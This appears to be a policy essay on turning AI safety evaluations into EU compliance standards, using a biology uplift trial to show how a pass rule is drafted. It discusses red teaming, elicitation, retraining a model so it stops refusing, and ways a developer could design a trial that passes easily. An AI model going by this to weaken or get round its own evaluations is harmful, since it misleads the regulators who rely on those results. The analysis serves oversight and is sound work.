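# What is lost when AI safety evaluations become compliance standards

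## How an evaluation becomes a legal test

AI companies, government institutes and university groups run safety evaluations to learn whether an AI model could cause serious harm or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. They change their methods often, partly because the models improve and partly because each round of testing reveals what the previous one missed. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to base rules on these tests, but a regulator deciding whether to fine a company or clear a product for sale needs a method that any competent laboratory can follow to the same verdict. The company also needs to know in advance what result counts as a pass.

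A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, or give someone else serious help in causing it. A *compliance test* is one whose authors fix the method and pass condition in advance, and whose result has legal or contractual effect. A single test could be both, but people disagree about whether such a test would still be good at finding danger.

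### How researchers test a model

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the *benchmark*, in which a program gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. In *red teaming*, people act as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse, changing their approach as they learn what works. A *human uplift study* resembles a clinical trial. One group of people does a task with a model's help, another group does the same task without it, and researchers take the difference in results as the model's contribution. For cyberattacks, testers also build a *simulated network* of computers arranged like a company's, tell the model to break in, and record how far it gets.

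A model's first attempt is a poor guide to its abilities in all of these. Evaluators therefore work on *elicitation*, which means bringing out the most a model can do, for example with tools, better prompts, more computing time or further training. A model that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers learn only that it failed with the tools, time and people they used. How much a failure should reassure them therefore depends on how hard they tried to elicit the ability.

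### Adaptivity, adversarial effort and coverage

*Adaptivity* is the freedom to change a test as models, threats and knowledge change. If every new model takes over the whole simulated network in an afternoon, the network no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Researchers who are free to change the test will replace the network with a harder one.

*Adversarial effort* is how hard, how skilfully and with what access the tester tries to make the system fail. Access matters as much as skill. A tester who can switch off a model's safeguards or train it further will usually find more failures than an equally skilled tester who can only type into the public product.

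Of all the ways a system could cause harm, *coverage* is the share that testing would reveal. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has a full list of those ways. Testers get a rough idea of it afterwards from incidents and from what other testers find.

A test can have plenty of one property and little of another. A benchmark of several thousand questions may cover dozens of routes to harm without testing any of them hard, while two experts who spend three months on a single kind of attack put in a great deal of effort but leave almost everything else unexamined. All three properties are also hard to reconcile with repeatability. Two good red teams will find different faults in the same model, so it is useful to hire both. In a compliance test, that difference is a defect because the verdict would depend on which team the company hired.

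### Four routes into law

Research of this kind can enter the law in several ways, which differ mostly in who writes the test and how far ahead of its use.

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to fill in the technical details of an EU law. The law states the aim in general terms, and the standard sets out what a maker has to do, measure and document.

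A *code of practice* is a voluntary text that companies sign to show how they plan to meet their duties. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable of these models, and much of it relies on documents that the developers write themselves. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses a commitment that requires a company to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company then describes the assignment in its own Safety and Security Framework.

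Legislators can also make such a document binding. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The developer, rather than the legislature, writes the test and faces penalties for departing from it.

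Finally, a government can do the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, tests models by agreement with their developers. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has the power to evaluate them itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which The Future Society and other civil-society groups urged EU leaders to use every enforcement measure, from evaluations up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to check.

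Of the four, the harmonised standard fixes a method earliest, is drafted by a committee, and offers a legal benefit that the EU's code does not. The effects of turning an evaluation into a legal test should therefore be clearest there.

### The European route, step by step

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman (the EU's watchdog for maladministration). The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does the same. EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard that has completed the whole process under the Act so far.

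The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards and specifies which legal requirements each should cover. It made its request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the law was final, and issued an amended request in June 2025. The Commission lists ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In a *conformity assessment*, the maker or an outside body decides whether a product meets the requirements.

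JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its participants come from more than twenty countries and must agree on the text, according to a committee presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on whether a draft fits the law, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

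Once a draft is mature, the national standards bodies open it to public enquiry, when anyone interested can comment. The CEN-CENELEC draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry version of EN 18286, went out in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC announced in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that they had approved the final text in June 2026, and they published it in July.

**Commission review.** Before a standard published by the standards bodies can have legal effect, the European Commission checks whether it does what the request asked and offers the protection the law requires. For the AI Act, the Commission's own staff do this, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission says a standard must be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests must be reproducible and must let a maker show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements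 should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources.

These criteria are sensible for a product standard, but a dangerous-capability evaluation would have trouble meeting them. Red teaming consists largely of choices that the tester makes on the spot, and adversarial effort is almost entirely a matter of competence and resources. The last criterion is aimed at the firms that make and sell a product, so it would not obviously stop a standard from requiring skill of an outside laboratory, but when a developer tests its own system, the tester and the firm are the same. The Commission also applies the checklist flexibly. EN 18286 is entirely about how a firm organises itself, because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, and the Commission still accepted it.

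An interim review in February 2025 gives some idea of how the Commission applies the list. Officials reviewed all the drafts that existed then and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, in place of EN 18286. It decided against this on the ground that the international standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses.

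**Citation in the Official Journal.** If the review goes well, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates this step for EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, about a year after the draft went out for enquiry and nearly three and a half years after the original request. Once cited, a standard forms part of EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. Drafts and committee minutes are treated differently because the Commission's position is that they are not law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

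Anyone who follows a cited standard gains a **presumption of conformity**, which means that authorities must treat them as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, limits the presumption to those requirements, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the law.

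In practice the presumption shifts the burden of proof. Take a firm that sells software for sorting job applications. The Act requires that people be able to oversee such a system properly. Without a cited standard on human oversight, the firm has to work out what "properly" means and be ready to defend its answer. If the firm has followed a cited standard, an authority that objects has to show that the system falls short of the law. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the firm may prove its case some other way, but it then loses this advantage. As enacted in 2024, the Act also lets makers of certain biometric systems assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or an official substitute in full. Otherwise they must go to a *notified body*, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

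The European Parliament or a member state can challenge a presumption by formally objecting that the cited standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to that standard. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but it kept the option open in case the finished standards fell short.

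### What exists at the end of 2026

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for the Act and describes the rest as still under development. The timeline gives the publication date as October, which is when the Commission cited the standard, EN 18286, though the text had been on sale since the summer. News since then has been about procedure. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

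According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 sets requirements for how an organisation defines, runs and maintains a quality management system, including its documentation and its control over a product's life cycle. The standard contains no test of a model. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which does not yet bind anyone because an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Article 17 and related duties. They will now apply from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

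The standards still in preparation cover subjects including risk management, cybersecurity, and datasets and bias. They all apply to what the Act calls *high-risk AI systems*, a category defined by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. The harms these standards address are wrongly rejected applicants and failed components. The cybersecurity standard, the closest in name to the tests described above, concerns protecting high-risk systems from attackers. The Act deals with a model's ability to attack someone else's network under its separate rules for general-purpose models.

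As of October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models. The law would allow such a request, since Article 40 offers the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models on the same terms as to high-risk systems. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which does not carry that presumption, although commentary on the Act sometimes says it does. The European Commission calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", and the European Parliament's research service reads the law the same way. Until a standard exists, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Its adherence counts as evidence, but the AI Office does not have to start by assuming that the developer has complied.

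Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and that developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The visible enforcement so far consists of questions to developers. In November, Uuk notes, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response.

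No European harmonised standard yet contains a dangerous-capability evaluation, so nobody has been able to compare such a test before and after it goes through the steps above. Much of the evidence about how the process would change one has to come by analogy from fields that have used fixed tests for decades. The nearest are IT security certification and medical devices. These analogies are imperfect because an AI model, unlike a firewall or a pacemaker, can show new abilities when someone finds a better way to prompt it.

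## What changes when one evaluation is written as a pass rule

One way to see how the conversion would change an evaluation is to try drafting a standard's clause from an existing study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is a good candidate. It describes the largest public human uplift study conducted in a physical laboratory, and the researchers published most of what a drafter would need, including the changes they made during the study.

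### The trial

The researchers tested whether AI chatbots help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of practical work that producing a virus requires. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a control group, which had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

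The team had registered its main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks. Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. The control group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points higher to 6.9 points lower. The interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but its results are also consistent with AI doubling the success rate.

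Other measures looked better for AI. Its users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues say the trial was too small for the low success rates it found. They had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. They also warn against reading the result as a worst-case estimate, and conclude that biosecurity policy has to rest on continuous testing rather than a single determination about current models.

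### Drafting the clause

**Which tasks.** The researchers could choose tasks that seemed informative and adjust them when they turned out badly, which they did several times. On the second day they added an easier threshold for moving on from the first task, because so few people were passing it. After the trial ended, but before anyone on the analysis team knew who had used AI, they cut the success threshold for another task to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies they had given participants made the original unrealistic. They reported these changes, which are defensible in research. A clause would have to forbid such changes, since a company that can move a threshold after the data are in can usually find one that suits it. The clause would therefore fix the tasks, the thresholds and the main outcome, even if the tasks proved too hard to be informative.

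The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of tasks. In this trial, AI would show a slight disadvantage under a clause that counts completed sequences and a fairly consistent advantage under one that counts intermediate steps.

A pass rule has to define a group of participants that any laboratory can recruit, which favours novices. Everyone in the trial had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. A later study could instead recruit graduate students or teams of experts. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors expects studies of expert teams to be necessary and much harder to run.

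Whoever writes the rule must also specify whom to count. On one of the core tasks, AI users did better, but the difference just missed significance when the researchers counted everybody (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions (P = 0.025). A researcher can report both results and let readers judge, but a pass rule must be based on one of them.

**Which model version.** Participants in the AI group could switch freely between three companies' models, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them partway through. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the best AI of mid-2025, which is useful to a policymaker but doesn't show whether any single product would pass. A compliance test would have to specify one model and keep it fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set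 of 33 proposed guidelines for such trials, also recommends fixing model versions, because an update mid-study makes it harder to tell what caused the result. The rule would also need to define how large an update has to be before the developer must test again. According to METR, four frontier models came out during this trial.

**How much elicitation.** Each participant got four hours of general training in using chatbots. Their use still varied enormously, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the most useful input. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies train people more. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends deliberately varying participants' training, the software tools around the model, the computing time and any extra training of the model, to find the conditions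 under which the model becomes dangerous. It also recommends testing the AI alone, to separate what the model can do from what its users get out of it.

The drafter of a pass rule will tend to require a set number of hours of training, whether four or forty, because an inspector can check the timesheets. It is hard to require that participants get the most out of the model, because no inspector could verify it. A laboratory that has delivered the hours has therefore complied, even if its participants are still using the model badly.

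The research group Active Site ran the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had one seat on the advisory board and no authority over the design. In a compliance test, the developer would normally pay, and a product launch would depend on the result. The clause could require blinded assessment, an outside statistician and registration of the analysis plan before the first session. These requirements are easy to write and audit, but competence is harder to specify. METR describes skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, as scarcer than money.

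### "No significant difference" as a pass

The last choice is which result counts as a pass. The obvious wording, taken from the trial's own summary, is that the model passes if people who use it do not succeed significantly more often than people who don't use it.

A result is *significant* at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. The *power* of a trial is its probability of finding a significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. European recommendations for trials of high-risk medical devices, set out in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, ask for at least 80% power with a two-sided 5% test. (A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction.)

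Suppose the trial has 76 people per group and 10% succeed without AI. It then has 80% power, by the standard formula, only if AI raises success by about 17 points, to 27%. If the true rise is 11 or 12 points, the chance of detecting it is about even, and smaller rises will usually go undetected. With the actual group sizes and the actual 6.6% success rate, 80% power requires a rise of about 16 points, which would more than triple the success rate.

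The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and is a little more sensitive. Even so, with five successes in the control group, AI users would have needed thirteen to reach significance, so twelve would have been a pass.

Under this wording, a developer is more likely to pass by running a small trial, and might run one just to save money, with no intent to cheat. A stricter significance threshold makes the problem worse. The *Principles and Guidelines* propose that researchers announcing a new effect of AI should meet a threshold of 0.5% rather than 5%, because false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. That is reasonable for a scientific claim, but in a pass rule of this kind it would raise the smallest effect that a trial of this size can reliably detect from about 16 points to about 21.

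At least one developer, Amazon, already uses a rule with this structure to decide whether a model gives novices material help in planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes the rule. Experts score plans from groups of 35 to 49 people each. A difference in scores between groups counts only if it is significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons, and is also at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It has to appear both when people write a plan with the model and when they use the model to improve an existing one. Several further criteria must also be met before Amazon concludes that the model provides uplift. Each condition has a rationale, but each also makes it harder for the model to fail.

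Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse these priorities, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They want 95% power, lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and a different kind of test when a study finds nothing.

### Making the developer show that the effect is small

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem before. A company selling a generic medicine has to show that it reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. For years, companies did this by finding no statistically significant difference between the two, provided the study's estimated power was at least 80%. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) showed that even with the power check, this method could favor less precise studies. Suppose two drugs count as equivalent if they differ by less than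 20 units, and a study finds a difference of 10. In his example, the drug passed if the standard error was 6 but failed if it was 2, because the difference was statistically significant only in the more precise study.

Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), favoured a procedure that starts by assuming the drugs differ and requires the company to disprove it. The confidence interval has to lie entirely inside limits chosen beforehand. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) describes this as the approach FDA guidelines still recommend. When only one direction matters, the test is called a *non-inferiority* test, because doctors use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. If this test were applied to uplift, the developer would have to show that AI does not raise success by more than the margin.

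Both rules can use the same 95% interval. A model fails the significance rule if the bottom of the interval is above zero, and it passes the non-inferiority rule only if the top is below the margin. The table compares the rules for a harmful model that raises success from 10% to 20% and a harmless one that leaves it at 10%, with a margin of ten percentage points. The figures are approximate, especially for the smallest trial.

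| People per group | Harmful model passes, significance rule | Harmful model passes, non-inferiority rule | Harmless model passes, non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 76 | 59% | 2.5% | 54% |
| 200 | 20% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 400 | 2% | 2.5% | over 99% |

Under the significance rule, the harmless model passes about 97% of the time whatever the size of the trial, so its developer gains nothing from recruiting more people. Under the non-inferiority rule, a small trial mostly hurts the developer who runs it. The developer needs about 142 people per group to give the harmless model an 80% chance of passing.

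Somebody has to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine it. Schuirmann wrote that the limits should be set by experts in medicine and pharmacology, "not by the statistician!" *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* reports a typical margin of eight percentage points. The top of the interval in the Hong trial was 6.9, so the AI models of mid-2025 would have passed with an eight-point margin and failed with a five-point one.

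An eight-point limit would allow the success rate to more than double from its starting point of 6.6%. A clause could instead set the limit as a ratio. The trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase, so the same data would fail a rule against doubling but pass a rule against a fivefold increase. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as their example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

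Tighter margins require larger, more expensive trials. At the actual trial's 6.6% success rate, if the model truly makes no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires about 97 people per group for a ten-point margin, 386 for five points and roughly 1,070 for three. METR puts the cost of the actual trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that average, the five-point version would cost more than $9 million, but the real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs were fixed.

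The non-inferiority rule also creates a new temptation, because the developer now benefits from anything that makes the two groups' results look alike. People in the control group might use a chatbot at home, a risk that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations. People in the AI group might hardly use theirs. The developer benefits most if the tasks are so hard that almost everyone fails with or without AI. With a ten-point margin, cutting the success rate without AI from 10% to 3% reduces the sample needed from about 142 people per group to about 46. Such a trial costs less and is easy to pass, but it provides very little evidence about the model.

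Medical statisticians call the missing quality *assay sensitivity*, which *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains as a study's ability to detect a real difference if there is one. A careful drafter would therefore require a minimum success rate in the control group, or add a third group that gets help known to work, such as a human tutor. If the tutored group did no better than the others, the trial would be void. The Hong trial, with five successes among 76 people, might well have missed the minimum success rate.

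### What the clause gains

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues aim to describe how people and AI systems interact rather than reach a verdict, and they see no objectively correct sample size for that purpose. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it is of little use to a regulator.

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that AI companies promise to watch for similar dangers but measure them with different tasks, scoring and reporting, so nobody can say whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. If two developers used the same clause, anyone could compare the widths and positions of their intervals. Researchers would also benefit. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and found that shared task libraries and versioned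 testing infrastructure were among the solutions emerging in the field.

The gain in repeatability is more limited, because fixing the method removes differences caused by two teams' judgement but not those caused by chance. With 142 people per group, the harmless model again has an 80% chance of passing, so two laboratories that follow the clause perfectly will still reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time. Reducing that to a tenth takes about 234 people per group. A legislator who wants the same answer from every laboratory therefore has to require more participants, and even then laboratories will continue to disagree about a model whose true effect lies close to the margin.

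Enforcement benefits most, because an authority could check that the developer registered the margin before the trial, recruited enough people, tested the version it later released and reported the outcome it had promised to report. The authority wouldn't need to be better at biology than the developer to make those checks. Even Amazon's lenient rule produced a definite result that people could act on. A model in development exceeded the thresholds in one of the four areas, radiological weapons, and Gupta and colleagues report that the company added safeguards and repeated the test until the model scored below the thresholds.

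## The case for standard tests

The freedom that a fixed test takes away matters only if developers would have used it well. Therefore, people who want standard tests soon compare a standard with what companies do when testing is voluntary, not with the best research. A clause requiring trials to include four hours of chatbot training would weaken testing at a company that would have provided forty hours, but improve it at one that would have run no trial.

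The European Commission and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC make this case for high-risk AI systems. Two proposals extend it to the most capable general-purpose models. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers at the policy institutes RAND and Interface, proposes an EU body that would write standards for evaluations and keep them current. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls for standards bodies to agree on which abilities developers should test for. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

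### A minimum for weak developers

The December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compares eight developers' accounts of their testing with what the EU's Code of Practice asks for. The Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described theirs. Google DeepMind gave its model between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic rewrote its prompts after studying why the model had failed. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

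Outside testing was more common. Five of the eight companies reported some, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud reported none. The Future of Life Institute found that the five meant quite different things by outside testing. The table gives the deepest and longest access each company said it had allowed any tester.

| Developer | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Testers' right to publish |
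|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not stated | After company review |
| OpenAI | Nine named groups, including a team at Microsoft, a major investor | Model without refusal training or filters | 2–3 weeks | After company review, or freely for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | Model with safety filters off | 3–5 weeks | Not stated; company staff write the reports |
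| xAI | Unnamed | Model without refusal training or filters | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy | Model without refusal training or filters | Not stated | Freely after release |

The entries for xAI and Z.ai come from their answers to a survey. A company that publishes nothing may still have tested thoroughly, so these counts measure disclosure better than effort. But nobody outside the five companies that disclose nothing about elicitation can tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or from weak elicitation.

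The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) shows the same divide. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The grades are the experts' opinions, but the gap between the top three and the bottom four is wide.

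Even a mediocre compulsory test would probably add something at the bottom of that list. The most dangerous abilities should appear first in the most capable models, but Pistillo argues that some abilities are becoming cheaper to produce, so more companies can build them. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said it had trained for about $5.6 million. An ability that a careful company finds and guards against can turn up later in a model whose developer reports no comparable search.

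A published test can also be too weak to support the conclusions readers might draw from it. Paskov and colleagues point to Meta's evaluation of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Anyone could download Llama 3 and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so the result was a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with it. The standards they have in mind would call for strong elicitation, including such retraining.

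### Results that can be compared

To compare two evaluation reports, a reader needs to know who did the testing, what access they had and how long they tested. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked whether reports provide this information. They drew up a list of nine items from 25 earlier papers on evaluation, then read 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. They scored each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

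The average was 0.86. Reports did best on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had tested (1.25). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), meaning how the testers were chosen and paid. The counts are easier to picture:

- Seven of the 20 reports specified what resources the testers had, such as their level of access, computing power or time.
- Four stated whether the work had gone through peer review or a similar check.
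- Three gave details of how testers were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline.
- None set out when the result would expire, for example after substantial further training of the model.

Reports from a single company could differ almost as much as reports from rivals. The averages for Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. Existing rules offered little help. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found that only 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only 2 for disclosure about access and resources.

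The scoring is coarse, as they acknowledge. The sample stops in early 2025 and covers only what testers wrote down. Even with complete reports, some results would be impossible to compare, because the wording of a benchmark's questions can substantially change a model's score. Paskov and colleagues cite one set of difficult science questions on which results were noisy across ten runs even when the wording stayed the same.

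Some proponents want standards to promote four qualities. An evaluation has *internal validity* if its result holds in the test setting, and *external validity* if the result also holds outside it. It is *reproducible* if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and *portable* if another institution can run it without rebuilding it. Portability would let a regulator run a developer's test instead of relying on the developer's summary.

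### Legal certainty and enforcement

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards promises companies a clear path to compliance and a lower risk of legal challenge. CEN-CENELEC similarly presents harmonised standards as a way to turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". Such standards would clearly help developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework relied on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with certain weapons, a phrase that Pistillo notes observers could reasonably interpret differently. A developer that decides its model falls below such a threshold can't be sure a regulator will agree. If a standard specified a trial and a ten-point margin, the developer would know before the trial began which results would put its model below the threshold.

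The Commission's own scientists expect standards to provide less certainty than this. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, says that standards must contain clear requirements, because guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity. But it also says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. In those cases, the standards should specify how companies choose suitable ones and what evidence they keep. A company would then know what it had to justify, but not exactly what result would satisfy the authorities.

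Regulators may also need precise requirements to enforce the rules, even where companies would rather not have them. Suppose a developer gives its model good tools during a test but never tries further training. To show a breach of the Code, the AI Office would have to establish that the state of the art included further training, and the developer's experts probably know more about that than the Office's do. If a standard required further training, an official could check the test records for it.

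Pistillo would make the thresholds themselves easier to check by breaking each dangerous ability into *precursory capabilities*, the smaller skills that it requires. To take over a company's network unaided, for instance, a model might need to find a way in, remember what it has learned and move from one machine to another. Standards bodies would agree on a list of such skills. Developers would refer to the list in their frameworks and commit to safeguards when a model acquired particular skills on it. Outsiders could verify a specific skill more easily than "meaningful" assistance, and the safeguards would start before the model had the full dangerous ability.

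Pistillo acknowledges that this might fail because experts may not agree on the skills, models may change faster than the list, and an international standard usually takes about three years. Pistillo replies that experts could begin with the parts they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, could settle a first version for formal bodies to develop later. An industry consortium's method for measuring the energy efficiency of computer servers became an international standard in this way. This is a reasonable way to start, but it would let the companies that have to pass the tests write the first draft.

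### Competition and small firms

A developer that tests carefully risks delaying its product while a less careful rival releases one. The cost of testing is minor for a large company, but the delay from weeks of laboratory sessions like those in the Hong trial, or from a result that calls for new safeguards, could matter much more. If every developer has to run the same tests, careful ones lose less ground to rivals by running them.

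Recent events suggest that this pressure is real. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some cited competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on the same verifiable terms. Their proposals leave open what would trigger the pause, and a standard test could provide that trigger.

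This evidence concerns promises to stop, however, and does not show that testing has declined in the same way. The same index praises OpenAI for a broader set of evaluations and varied outside testing.

A European standard would also protect careful companies only from rivals that want to sell in Europe. Paskov and colleagues cite estimates that the EU makes up 15% to 22% of the AI market, and think this share is enough to influence what developers do elsewhere.

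The argument that standards help small firms has less support. In theory, a firm that can follow a published method doesn't have to invent its own. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, accept that well-designed standards can cut costs, but in interviews with 23 organisations building AI applications they heard worries about high annual costs and too little time to prepare. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that complying through harmonised standards costs small and medium-sized firms about €200,000 a year or more. It also estimates that implementing a single standard takes 6 to 12 months, at a time when CEN and CENELEC were planning about 35.

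Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has interests on both sides of this question. The EU has since postponed the duties, which eases the time pressure. More importantly, the €200,000 is what a firm would spend with standards. Whether standards make entry cheaper also depends on what it would cost to prove compliance without them.

Few small firms train models that need dangerous-capability evaluations, but small organisations do run such evaluations. Paskov and colleagues want these organisations to have shared software that makes another group's test almost "plug and play", building on tools such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. They also warn that too much procedure could discourage new evaluators from entering a field already short of skilled people.

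### A taskforce to keep standards current

Paskov and colleagues don't think standards are automatically useful, and say that rigid ones could do harm. Their taskforce of vetted independent researchers would publish standards for evaluations and revise them regularly, for example every twelve months, or sooner if something urgent came up. It would also identify the kinds of evaluation that a standard would not make safer.

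The taskforce would approve outside evaluators, review their fitness periodically, and audit methods and results before and after a model's release. Part of this design follows the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Developers would commit to giving the taskforce the access it needed, including versions of the model without safeguards and a way to train the model further.

Paskov and colleagues considered leaving the job to CEN and CENELEC but preferred to place the taskforce inside one of two bodies created by the AI Act, its scientific panel or its advisory forum. Both already have links to regulators and can assemble experts quickly. The strongest proposal for standardising these evaluations therefore avoids the usual European route. The paper lists three weaknesses in the proposal: the taskforce might be unable to match industry salaries, its procedures might slow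 it down, and its existence might give people a false sense of security.

### When common reporting is enough

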